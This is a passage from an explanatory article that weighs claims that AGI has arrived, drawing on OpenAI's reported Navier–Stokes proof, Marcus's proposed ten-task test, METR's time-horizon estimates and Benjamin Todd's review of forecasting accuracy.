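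Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proof. Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society notes that abilities spread across several systems do not all belong to one of them. This matters more for Brockman's claim, which named Astra, than for Huang's, which could be about AI in general.

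Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, replied to Huang by pointing to a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had already proposed. The test has ten very different tasks, and they would count success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Unlike Huang and Brockman, Marcus had committed to a result that would count against him, though people can dispute the choice of tasks.

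The evaluation organisation METR measures something narrower, a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025. METR now estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, around the end of August 2027.

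That extrapolation has everything Huang's and Brockman's claims lacked, including a date on which it could turn out to be wrong. It isn't a forecast of AGI, though, because the tasks largely involve software and an employer would want more than a 50% success rate. METR's results are strong evidence that AI can now do long stretches of skilled technical work, but much weaker evidence about its ability in law, teaching or nursing.

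If AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, it's no longer silly to say it has arrived, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it has. On Irpan's stricter definition, which also covers physical work, AGI almost certainly hasn't arrived.

### How other forecasters did

Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue are easier to check. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its effects, reviewed 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and the superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

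Todd was more bullish than most but still greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Errors this large, and mostly in the same direction, are a reason to be wary of long timelines that assume slow progress over the next year or two. They are less relevant to LeCun's objection, which isn't about speed. Company leaders were the exception in Todd's review because they had expected slightly too much progress, which is a small reason to discount what Huang and Brockman say.
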